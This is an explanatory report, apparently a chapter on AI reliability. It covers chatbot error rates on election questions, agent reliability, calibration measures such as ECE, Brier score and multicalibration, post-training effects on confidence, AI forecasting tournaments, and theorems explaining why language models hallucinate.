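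Engineers can run several programs and compare their outputs, but how much this improves reliability depends on whether the programs fail independently. If they do, two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours will rarely fail together. Butler and Finelli objected that engineers cannot simply assume independence, and that demonstrating it would take as much testing as before. A 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson supports them. They ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million test cases, and the versions failed together much more often than independent programs would. Checking one chatbot's answer with another calls for the same caution, since both may have learned the same mistake from the same web pages.

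Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They considered someone who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and then watches it run for $t$ hours without a failure. The chance that it will run for another $s$ hours without one is about

$$\frac{t}{t+s}.$$

A year without a failure therefore gives only even odds of another such year. Greater confidence requires other evidence, such as a proof or a long record with similar programs.

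Both papers show that testing before release cannot establish that level of reliability, but neither shows that software cannot reach it. Mass use can provide the missing hours, though drivers bear the risk while the evidence is collected. A million cars, each driven for an hour a day, accumulate 300 million hours in 300 days, which is enough to test the target of $10^{-8}$ failures per hour that an architect of driver-assistance systems gave Bosch and colleagues.

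### Error rates in real use

Chatbots make errors on everyday questions often enough that a sample of ordinary size can measure the rate. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI Overviews. The researchers used common queries exactly as Google's autocomplete suggested them. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9 per cent of October's answers about voting logistics stated an inaccurate or outdated fact. The errors in 5.9 per cent of these answers could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

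The average covers large differences between chatbots. By Gardner's figures, about a third of Claude's answers about voting contained false or out-of-date information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Anthropic's partial explanation was that part of the test used Claude's interface for developers, where some safeguards may have been inactive (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, NPR). The nonprofit said it got similar results on the web interface.

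Two other studies from 2026 tested chatbots on elections. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, has a data set of 2,400 responses, 400 from each of six models, to prompts about ten US states. For the other study, the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

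| Reported by | Answers counted | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardner | Voting logistics, October | Could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| Gardner | Voting logistics, October | A stated fact was inaccurate or outdated | 13.9% |
| ISD | Generic prompts in English | Could meaningfully mislead a user | 12% |
| ISD | Generic prompts in English | Incomplete, inaccurate or outdated | 29% |
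| Bloomberg Government | Questions about elections | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Bloomberg Government | Questions about elections | Failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

The rates range from 6 to 90 per cent. Differences in questions, models and dates explain part of the spread, but within each study a broader definition of failure alone more than doubles the rate. More than half of ISD's 29 per cent consists of incomplete or unclear answers, which are not hallucinations. The rates of misleading answers, 5.9 and 12 per cent, are the most relevant to someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot what time the polls close.

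Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, counted claims instead of answers. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they entered 55,393 trending queries into Google and collected the AI-written summaries shown above the results. They split the summaries into 98,020 claims and compared each with the web pages its summary cited. The pages did not support 11.0 per cent of the claims: they contradicted 2.7 per cent, gave conflicting information about 1.4 per cent, and did not address 7.0 per cent.

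These figures measure whether claims match their cited sources, not whether the claims are true. One summary named a website that sold tickets for the Coachella music festival. None of the cited pages mentioned that website, but the claim may still have been true. A claim that repeats a false statement from a cited page passes the test.

Summaries in the study contained about 13 claims on average. If each claim independently had an 11 per cent chance of being unsupported, only 22 per cent of summaries that long would have no unsupported claims. The real share is probably higher, because unsupported claims are likely to cluster, but an 11 per cent rate is still much worse for a reader than it sounds.

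Xu and colleagues used another language model to compare the claims with the pages, so their measurement has its own error rate. People rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and disagreed with two. They found no mistakes among the 20 claims the model had marked as not addressed, but with so few checked, the error rate for that label could still be as high as about 14 per cent (the 95 per cent confidence limit from the exact version of the rule of three).

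### Agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, for instance by searching websites, writing files and sending messages. Developers usually report the share of tasks that an agent completes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates reliability from this average. Drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people, it divides reliability into four dimensions: whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task (consistency), whether it copes when conditions change (robustness), whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail (predictability), and how much harm its failures do (safety).

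Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in consistency. Suppose each attempts the same ten tasks many times and succeeds in 80 per cent of its attempts. Agent A always completes the same eight tasks and always fails the other two. Agent B fails each task a fifth of the time, at random. Once A's users know its two weak tasks, they can do those themselves and leave the rest to A. B's users can't rely on it for any task, and its chance of completing a given task five times in a row is 33 per cent. But if a dependable check exists, as it does in mathematics, B may be the better agent. Retrying doesn't help A with its two weak tasks, whereas B can retry any task it fails and will succeed within three attempts 99 per cent of the time.

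An agent can be consistent without being robust. It might book train tickets perfectly until the railway redesigns its website. Predictability would limit the damage, because the agent could then stop and ask for help instead of booking the wrong train.

An agent can also fail during a task even when the final result is correct. It might book the right train but send the traveller's passport details to the wrong address. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) therefore recommends measuring the whole course of a task. It also notes that most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic, which makes a plain error rate a poor guide to risk. Suppose one agent fails in 1 task in 100, at a cost of $10 each time. Another fails in only 1 in 1,000, but 1 in 100 of its failures deletes a customer database worth $1 million. The second agent has a tenth of the error rate but about a hundred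 times the expected loss, roughly $10 per task instead of 10 cents. A company that tried the second agent on 1,000 tasks would have a 99 per cent chance of seeing no deletions.

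## Calibration: confidence that matches the frequency of being right

An error rate describes a batch of answers, but a system can also attach a confidence, such as 80 per cent, to each answer. Calibration, the fourth of the five standards, checks these confidences by counting, for example, how many of the answers given at 80 per cent were right.

### Dawid's weather forecaster

The idea comes from weather forecasting. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, considers a meteorologist who each day gives a probability of rain for the next day. If the meteorologist is well calibrated, it rains in the long run as often as forecast at each probability. For example, of the days given a 30% chance of rain, it rains on 30%. Dawid cites evidence that experienced weather forecasters come close to this.

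For a system that answers questions, perfect calibration on a given set of questions means that

$$\Pr(\text{the answer is right} \mid \text{its confidence is } p) = p$$

for every confidence $p$ that the system uses. The definition does not mention the "true" probability that it will rain tomorrow, or that a particular answer is right. That is an advantage, because nobody can observe such a probability. Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth (2026), in *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning*, give the example of a patient's risk of developing sepsis in the next twelve hours. No two patients have exactly the same history, so nobody can rerun the case and count. People can only count over groups of cases, and calibration picks out the groups by the forecast itself.

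Dawid's main theorem shows that forecasters who get feedback every day, and whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, must be certain that they will be well calibrated in the long run, however bad their record so far. Dawid saw this as a problem for the theory, since no sensible forecaster is that sure. It also gives users a reason to judge forecasters by their records rather than their own assurances.

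### Three systems and two scores

Imagine three systems that each answer 1,000 questions. Flat-80 assigns 80 per cent confidence to every answer and gets 800 right. Split assigns 95 per cent confidence to 800 answers and gets 760 of them right. It assigns 20 per cent to the other 200 and gets 40 right. Flat-99 assigns 99 per cent to every answer and gets 900 right.

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by how often the system uses each level of confidence:

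$$\text{ECE} = \sum_p \Pr(\text{confidence} = p)\,\bigl|\Pr(\text{right} \mid p) - p\bigr|.$$

Flat-80 and Split both have an ECE of zero. Flat-99 is right 90 per cent of the time at 99 per cent confidence, so its ECE is 0.09.

A tiny change in confidence can cause a large change in ECE, as Gopalan and Hu (2025) show in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*. Suppose a system always gets one question right and another wrong, and gives 50 per cent confidence to both answers. Its ECE is zero. If its confidence shifts to 50.1 per cent for the right answer and 49.9 per cent for the wrong one, each answer is in its own group and the ECE jumps to 0.499. In practice researchers pool similar confidences into bins, but then the result depends on where the bins begin and end. With a bin from 45 to 55 per cent, this system's ECE returns to zero, but with a boundary at 50 it stays at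 0.499. Small differences in ECE between two studies therefore mean little. Gopalan and Hu survey several replacements, none of which has every property they would like.

The Brier score is the other common measure. It is the average squared distance between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. For Flat-80 it is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. As Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, explain, the score is the sum of two parts: a calibration error, and the variance that remains among cases with the same forecast. The second part divides again, into the variance of the outcomes overall minus the amount that the forecasts explain. If $a_p$ is the share of right answers at confidence $p$, $w_p$ the share of answers given at that confidence, and $\bar a$ the accuracy overall, then

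$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_p w_p (p - a_p)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\sum_p w_p (a_p - \bar a)^2}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{\bar a (1 - \bar a)}_{\text{base uncertainty}}.$$

| System | Right answers | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat-80 | 800 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Split | 800 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
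| Flat-99 | 900 | 0.008 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.098 |

Flat-80 and Split are equally accurate and perfectly calibrated, but only Split's user knows which answers to check. Split's 200 answers at 20 per cent confidence contain 160 of its 200 errors, so checking them leaves 40 errors. Flat-80's user has to pick 200 answers at random and will find about 40 errors, leaving about 160. Flat-99 starts with only 100 errors, but checking 200 answers at random leaves about 80, twice as many as remain in Split's answers.

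AUROC measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Flat-80 and Flat-99 score 0.5, no better than chance, and Split scores 0.875. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, not their values. If Split gave 60 and 50 per cent instead of 95 and 20, its AUROC would be the same, but it would be badly calibrated.

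The Brier score needs more careful interpretation for chatbots than for weather forecasts. Forecasters in the same town all face the same uncertainty about rain, but a chatbot's confidence is scored against whether its own answer is right. A chatbot that got every question wrong, with 0 per cent confidence each time, would have a perfect Brier score and be useless, so the score is only meaningful alongside accuracy.

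### Acting on the numbers

The best argument for calibration as a kind of trustworthiness is that a user who acts on calibrated forecasts as if they were true does at least as well as they would by following any other rule based only on the forecasts. Georgy Noarov and Aaron Roth made this argument in *Calibration for Decision Making* (2024).

Suppose a researcher needs all 1,000 answers for a report. Checking an answer takes one minute and always exposes an error, while an error that slips through takes 15 minutes to deal with later. If $p$ is the chance that an answer is right, checking it is worthwhile when $15(1-p)$ is more than 1, or when $p$ is below about 93 per cent. With Flat-80, a researcher who takes the confidence at face value checks everything, which takes 1,000 minutes. With Split, the researcher checks only the 200 doubtful answers and loses 15 minutes to each of the 40 errors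 among the others, for a total of 200 + 40 × 15 = 800 minutes. With Flat-99, there seems to be no reason to check anything, and the 100 errors take up 1,500 minutes. Flat-99 is the most accurate of the three systems but uses the most time, and 500 of those minutes are due to overconfidence, since checking everything would have taken 1,000.

Collina and colleagues give a short general proof. Take all the answers with confidence $p$. If the system is calibrated, a share $p$ of them are right, so any action has the same average payoff over this group as it would if each answer had a chance $p$ of being right. The best action for that chance is therefore the best for the group. A rival rule based only on the confidence can't distinguish between answers in the group, so it can't do better. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and the ECE is at most $\epsilon$, the average payoffs of the chosen action and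 its rival can each be off by at most $\epsilon$, so the user loses at most $2\epsilon$. For Flat-99, this bound is 0.18 of the 15-minute range, or 2.7 minutes a question, while the actual loss was half a minute.

The definition of calibration doesn't depend on how much an error would harm the user. A nurse for whom an error is a disaster and a quiz player who hardly minds one can therefore act on the same probabilities, each with their own cut-off. Neither has to search past forecasts to find that cut-off, as users of Vashistha and Farahi's well-ranked but miscalibrated models must. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) prove that forecasts are calibrated in the long run if and only if people who act on them have nothing to regret, whatever their goals, provided the possible gains and losses are bounded. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) puts the point in terms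 of money. Nobody loses in the long run by taking bets that look favourable on a calibrated forecaster's numbers, while an uncalibrated forecaster's numbers can make losing bets look good.

However, the guarantee compares face-value trust only with other rules based solely on the stated confidence. A user who also sees the question often knows more. If Flat-80 names the capital of France, 80 per cent is plainly too low, and a user who applies that knowledge will do better than one who follows the number. If the confidence never varies, "as good as any rule based on the forecasts" only means as good as any rule that treats every answer alike.

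### Calibration without knowledge

As Dawid pointed out, a meteorologist who gave the yearly average as the chance of rain every day would be calibrated. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) proved that a forecaster who knows nothing, not even the average, can become calibrated on any sequence of events.

Forecasting can be treated as a game against an opponent, Nature, that chooses the weather. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, Nature wins by sending rain whenever the forecast is below 50 per cent and a dry day otherwise, so every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. But a forecaster who can also choose at random can get the stated and actual frequencies as close as anyone likes, provided Nature must choose the weather before the random choice is made.

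One simple way to achieve calibration uses only the forecaster's own record. Suppose forecasts can be 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 per cent. It can't have rained less often than forecast on the 0 per cent days, or more often than forecast on the 100 per cent days. So either some forecast has been exactly right, or there are two neighbouring forecasts, say 40 and 50, where it has rained too often at the lower number and too seldom at the higher one. The forecaster picks one of the pair at random. Rain makes the record at 40 worse and the record at 50 better, and a dry day does the opposite. With the right odds, the two effects nearly cancel whatever the weather, and over time the errors shrink relative to the number of days.

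So calibration alone isn't evidence of expertise. A program with no medical knowledge could become calibrated on medical questions just by getting feedback after each answer. Foster and Hart conclude that people should test experts by the Brier score, because randomizing forecasts can't lower the part of it that depends on sorting cases well. When each day's outcome is a fair coin toss, nobody can score below 0.25.

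Foster and Hart also show that a forecaster can become calibrated without giving up real knowledge. If it rained on only 40 per cent of the days with a 70 per cent forecast, the forecaster can announce 40 whenever the old method gives 70. The days stay in the same groups, and only the announced number changes. A running version of this correction replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days with the same forecast. They prove that this removes the error due to miscalibration in the long run, whatever the sequence of weather.

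Relabelling Flat-99's answers from 99 to 90 per cent makes it perfectly calibrated and lowers its Brier score from 0.098 to 0.09. It still can't separate its right answers from its wrong ones, and Split still has the better score despite making 100 more errors. Anyone with a record of past answers can easily correct miscalibrated confidence levels, but poor discrimination is harder to fix because the system needs information that it didn't have or didn't use.

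### Groups and changing conditions

Calibration is an average, so it can hold overall and fail for some of the people who rely on it. Suppose Flat-80 answered 765 of 900 English questions correctly, but only 35 of 100 Welsh ones. The total is still 800 and the ECE is still zero, but a Welsh speaker who trusts the stated 80 per cent confidence will get a wrong answer about two times in three.

In 2018, Úrsula Hébert-Johnson, Michael Kim, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum proposed a remedy they called multicalibration. It requires forecasts to be calibrated within every group on a list. The groups may overlap, so a question can count as Welsh, medical and about a child. Gopalan and Hu point out that this also partly answers the objection about ignorance. No single number is right for both the English and the Welsh questions, so a system can pass only if its confidence reflects the difference.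 With a rich enough list of groups, the forecasts must also have a low error by ordinary measures such as the Brier score.

This protects only the groups that someone thought to list. The standard definition also multiplies each group's calibration error by the group's share of the cases. For the Welsh questions that gives 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045, so Flat-80 would pass a test with a tolerance of 0.05. A smaller tolerance requires many more examples. No list can guarantee calibration for an individual, because a group of one has no frequency. Two forecasters may give 60 and 30 per cent for the same day and both be calibrated, since each number is an average over a different set of days.

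Users who suspect that their group has been overlooked can adjust how they act on the forecasts. Rothblum and Yona (2023) work out which cut-off a doctor should use when the forecasts for a subgroup may be off by a known amount. The safest cut-off, meaning the one with the smallest possible regret, differs from the best one for calibrated forecasts.

Full calibration takes too much data when a forecast covers many possible outcomes, as in a diagnosis. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* instead requires only that forecasts be accurate on average over the cases that lead to the same decision. If a doctor chooses between antibiotics, surgery and waiting, there are only three such groups of cases. Adjusting forecasts to meet this requirement improved decisions in a test on images of skin lesions. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) proves that if forecasts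 meet this weaker condition, acting on them at face value is the best policy in the worst case.

Changed conditions are harder to deal with because calibration depends on both the system and the set of questions, and the questions people ask will change. If Split's 95 per cent answers include the names of government ministers and an election replaces most of them, the system can still give the old names with 95 per cent confidence, and people won't be able to detect the problem from its past record.

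In theory, forecasts can stay calibrated even if conditions change every week, because Foster and Vohra's guarantee holds for every sequence of events. Collina and colleagues describe methods that do the same for many groups at once. These methods require prompt feedback on whether each forecast came true, which weather services get and chatbots mostly don't. They also guarantee calibration only as a long-run average. Suppose a system gave equally many answers at 80 per cent confidence in each of two years, and was right 60 per cent of the time in the first and 100 per cent in the second. It would be perfectly calibrated over the two years, even though its stated confidence misled users in each.

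### What post-training does to confidence

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer to a multiple-choice question, so researchers can test its calibration without asking it to state its confidence. Free-form answers require other methods. The best-known test is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which compared the model's probability for an answer with how often that answer was right on part of an exam called MMLU. The base model's probabilities closely matched those frequencies, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007. After post-training, which included reinforcement learning, the ECE was 0.074.

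The formula for the reward step suggests why this happens. Suppose a calibrated base model faces many similar questions with two options and gives option A a probability of 60 per cent each time, so A is right 60 per cent of the time. Because A is right more often than the other option, it earns a higher reward on average. If the difference in average reward is $3\beta$, training multiplies the odds of A by $e^3$, or about 20, and its probability rises to 97 per cent. The model is now more accurate because it picks the better option nearly every time, but A is still right only about 60 per cent of the time. A reward for right answers favours the most likely answer but does not keep its probability matched to how often it is right.

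Human raters may add to the problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites a finding that reward models, the programs that stand in for human raters during training, tend to favour confident responses whether or not they are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the chat format, since models trained on it are more confident in an answer that appears as their own output than in the same answer from the user.

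Other studies from 2026 show that the damage depends on the kind of post-training and is reversible. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) further trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model whose training had ended with reinforcement learning, in three ways on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, lowered the ECE to 0.034, with an AUROC of 0.879. More reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy only by raising accuracy.

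*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) seems to contradict this, reporting that supervised fine-tuning can make calibration significantly worse. The choice of test probably explains the difference. In *Know When You're Wrong*, the training data covered all seven test tasks, while the multilingual study trained on one kind of material and tested on another. If so, fine-tuning can teach a model how often it is right on familiar tasks, but this doesn't carry over well to unfamiliar ones. In the multilingual study, the problem was partly fixed by label smoothing, which trains the model to give each example token a probability slightly below 100 per cent. This reduced calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy.

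Reinforcement learning may do less harm to discrimination. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained three versions of another small Qwen model on the same maths problems: one by supervised fine-tuning, one by reinforcement learning and one by distillation, in which a stronger model corrects the student's own attempts token by token. They write about calibration, but they tested whether higher confidence goes with success. Their measure of confidence is how sharply the model's probability is concentrated on a few tokens, which isn't a probability of being right and so can't match the frequency of being right.

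For the model trained by reinforcement learning, the result depended on when Li and colleagues measured its confidence. Before the model began to reason, its confidence had an average AUROC of 0.32, well below the 0.5 expected by chance, so it tended to be more confident about the problems it would fail. After it had finished, its confidence was useful for selecting solutions. When Li and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem and took the most common answer, it was right 57.4 per cent of the time. Counting only the most confident tenth of the solutions raised this to 62.8 per cent, but lowered the fine-tuned model's result from 59.8 to 54.4 per cent. Two of the four tests have only 30 problems each, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the reversal between the start and the end of the reasoning appears in the average over all four.

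### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting contests test the confidence of much stronger systems, on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has run a series in which AI systems and a team of ten professional forecasters give probabilities for the same events. In the spring of 2026 they shared 99 questions, and Metaculus scored the ten best bots as a team. If an event happens, the bots' score is

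$$100 \times \ln\frac{\text{bots' probability}}{\text{professionals' probability}}.$$

If the bots gave an event a 70 per cent chance and the professionals gave it 80, the bots lose 13 points if it happens and gain 41 if it doesn't. This scoring rule rewards both calibration and discrimination. Like the Brier score, it is "proper", meaning that forecasters can expect to do best by reporting the probability they believe.

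| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means the bots typically gave 18 per cent less probability to what happened than the professionals did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a statistical tie, with a score of −0.26, or a difference of about 0.3 per cent. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot.

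Other contests have produced similar results. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot was leading the summer's Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, on 20 August, and AFP later reported that AI systems had taken the top two places. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically level with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests. That comparison is weaker, because the human forecasts date from 2024 and the institute had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result and says that language models haven't equalled superforecasters in the firm's own work for clients. The firm sells superforecasters' predictions, and it concedes that its sample is small. The Metaculus series is better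 evidence that the best AI systems now match professionals at putting probabilities on events a few months away, because both sides answer the same questions in the same week.

These systems build on a language model by searching the news, making several forecasts and combining them. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most of the winners also recalibrate the result and cap very high and very low probabilities. Their developers can make these adjustments because the questions resolve within months, which gives them a record of outcomes to correct against. There is no such record for a chatbot's answers about medieval history unless somebody checks them.

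## Why generative models guess

A base model can be well calibrated and still state many falsehoods, and Kalai and colleagues have proved that for some kinds of fact it must. They trace guessing to two causes. Pretraining produces a model that fills gaps in its training text with plausible guesses. Developers then compare finished models on tests that can award a point for a guess but never for "I don't know". The current version of the argument appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. Its mathematics is secure, but there is less direct evidence that test scores are why finished models still guess.

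### Writing and judging

A model that writes only true statements must, at least implicitly, separate true statements from false ones. Kalai and colleagues make this idea precise by using a model's probabilities to judge whether statements are true.

They start with a finite set of plausible texts, some valid and the rest errors. "I don't know" counts as valid. They assume that the training text contains no errors, which favours the model, since real training text contains many. The judge then faces a test. Half the texts in it are valid and come up as often as they do in the source of the training text. The other half are errors picked at random. If $|E|$ is the number of possible errors, the judge accepts a text when the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, and otherwise rejects it. For every base model,

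$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model writes an error, $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of test texts that the judge gets wrong, $|V|$ is the number of valid texts, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration.

In a hypothetical village of 100 people, every text gives one person's birthday, and all 100 people come up equally often. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so there are 100 valid texts and 36,400 errors. The model has seen 80 of the birthdays and gives each of those texts a probability of 1 per cent. It also gives each of the other 20 people 1 per cent, but has to spread it evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets about 0.00274 per cent, just below the threshold of 1/36,400, or about 0.00275 per cent.

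The judge therefore rejects every date for those 20 people, including the true one. It misclassifies 20 per cent of the valid texts and none of the errors, which is 10 per cent of the whole test. The theorem doubles this to 20 per cent, then subtracts $|V|/|E|$, which is 0.3 per cent, and $\delta$, which is zero. This guarantees an error rate of at least 19.7 per cent. The actual rate is 19.9 per cent, because the model picks the right date for an unfamiliar person once in 365 tries.

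The factor of 2 arises because valid texts make up only half of the test. Rejecting a true birthday that accounts for 1 per cent of the training text therefore adds only half a percentage point to the judge's error rate. When the model writes, it puts other dates in that full 1 per cent of its output, and nearly all of them are false. The term $|V|/|E|$ allows for lucky guesses and is small when falsehoods greatly outnumber truths.

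$\delta$ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts it puts above the threshold and the share of the training text that they make up. In the village these texts are the 80 familiar birthdays, and both figures are 80 per cent, so $\delta$ is zero. Requiring a small $\delta$ is a much weaker condition than calibration of stated confidence, because it compares two totals at a single threshold. A model that gave every text in the set the same probability would meet it without having learned anything, since no text would be above the threshold.

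Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero. It minimises a loss, which is the average of $-\log \hat p(x)$ over the training texts, where $\hat p(x)$ is the model's probability for text $x$. Suppose the texts above the threshold make up 80 per cent of the training text, but the model gives them only 70 per cent. Multiplying their probabilities by a number $s$ slightly above 1, and then scaling everything so that it adds up to one, lowers the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the loss at $s = 1$ is exactly $\delta$ in size:

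$$\delta = \left|\frac{d\,\text{loss}}{ds}\right|_{s=1}.$$

So as long as $\delta$ is not zero, training can still reduce the loss. A model flexible enough to make this kind of adjustment should end up with a small $\delta$.

A model can escape the guarantee by giving up calibration. Suppose the village model moves its spare 20 per cent to "I don't know", a sentence that never occurs in the village's texts. It now makes no errors. But all of its probability is on texts above the threshold, which make up only 80 per cent of the training text, so $\delta$ is 0.2 and the guarantee disappears. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) apply the same check to a model that only outputs "I don't know", which never errs and has a $\delta$ close to 1. Pretraining penalises such models. The village model gives the 20 unfamiliar birthdays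 zero probability, so its loss would be infinite on any text containing one of them.

### Facts that appear only once

The theorem does not give the judge's error rate. For birthdays, that rate depends on how many are missing from the training text. Nobody can count missing facts directly, but in 1953 I. J. Good published a method, devised by Alan Turing, for estimating them.

Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, 20 of them each the only one of its species on the list. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20 per cent. Crossing out one entry at random and treating it as the next bird shows why. Its species is missing from the other 99 entries only if it was one of those 20.

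The singleton rate applies this to training text. It is the share of training examples that answer a question no other example answers. Kalai and colleagues use it for "arbitrary facts", where each question has one correct answer that no pattern can predict. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta,$$

where sr is the singleton rate, $\min_c |E_c|$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and $N$ is the number of training examples.

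The table shows this calculation for birthdays, with a singleton rate of 20 per cent, 364 wrong dates per person and $\delta = 0$. The last column gives an upper limit on the error rate of a calibrated model that Kalai and colleagues describe in a second part of the theorem.

| Training examples | Subtracted for the number of wrong dates | Subtracted for chance variation | Guaranteed error rate | A calibrated model can stay below |
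|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.5% | 11.8% | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 0.5% | 1.5% | 18.0% | 20.1% |

In simpler terms, Kalai and colleagues say that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthday facts. The minimum rate guaranteed by their formula approaches 20 per cent as the training set grows, but with fewer than 300,000 examples the formula gives no guarantee.

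In the proof by Kalai and colleagues, the number of facts that appear once in the training text indicates how many facts the model has never seen. The facts that appear once are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong, since the model may remember every fact it has seen. Training can't depend on a date that the training text does not contain, so the proof can treat the true date as if it were drawn at random after training. On average, the judge then does no better than a coin toss on these unseen facts, whichever dates the model favours.

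Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the problem, because the theorem already allows for it. A calibrated base model declines a question about as often as the writers of such text do. But writers decline when they lack a fact themselves, and the facts they lack don't match the gaps in the model's training. Someone who writes an obituary, for example, usually has the date of birth, even if the model's training data didn't include it.

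The singleton rate for capitals of countries is practically zero, so the theorem does not imply that models must get any of them wrong, and they rarely do. Models are notorious for inventing titles of books and articles, even though most real titles appear on many web pages. The singleton rate can't explain these errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

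A poor model can err even when the training text contains everything it needs. In the 1980s and 1990s, many language models predicted each word from only the previous two. Such a model can't distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from the same sentence with "He", because the previous two words are "out of" in both cases. If the two sentences are equally common, it will get the ending, "her mind" or "his mind", wrong at least half the time. Letter counting is a more recent example. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a version that reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Better models can remove errors of this kind, but no improvement in the model can supply a birthday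 that was missing from its training text.

### Tests and extensions of the theory

The bound for arbitrary facts grew out of an earlier theorem. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, considered a model that writes without any question to answer. Their example of an arbitrary fact is that a certain Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. They proved that, with a probability of at least 99 per cent, the hallucination rate is at least

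$$\text{share of facts seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - 300\,\frac{\text{facts}}{\text{possible falsehoods}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt n},$$

where $n$ is the number of training documents.

This works well for lunches, because false combinations of people, dishes and places far outnumber the true ones. It fails for birthdays, because there are only 364 falsehoods for each fact. The third term is then 300/364, or 82 per cent, which more than cancels a singleton rate of 20 per cent. The later theorem subtracts only half a per cent here, and it also covers questions and abstentions.

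Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the 2024 theorem on very simple models that predict each word from the one before it. They trained the models on 10,000 statements about films and varied how often facts were repeated. The models produced almost no false statements when no fact appeared just once, but about half of their statements were false when every fact did. A perfectly calibrated model should have produced even more false statements, but the theorem subtracts miscalibration from the minimum rate it predicts, and miscalibration rose with the share of facts seen once.

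If miscalibration lowers the guaranteed hallucination rate, adding some on purpose might make a model hallucinate less. Miao and Kearns tried this on four older language models, which they trained further on 10,000 invented biographies. For the smallest, T5-Small, they repeated 5 per cent of the examples ten times near the end of training. The model became overconfident about those examples, and its hallucination rate fell by about 40 per cent. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly the same, though ordinary training would have kept improving it.

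The results depended on the type of model. In two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots, late repetition raised the hallucination rate, while early repetition lowered it by 8 to 10 per cent. Repetition may also make a model bring up the repeated facts too often. The experiments support the direction the theory predicts but don't give a figure for a modern chatbot. They are also not fully independent of the theory, because the journal that published them lists its originators, Kalai and Vempala, as the reviewers.

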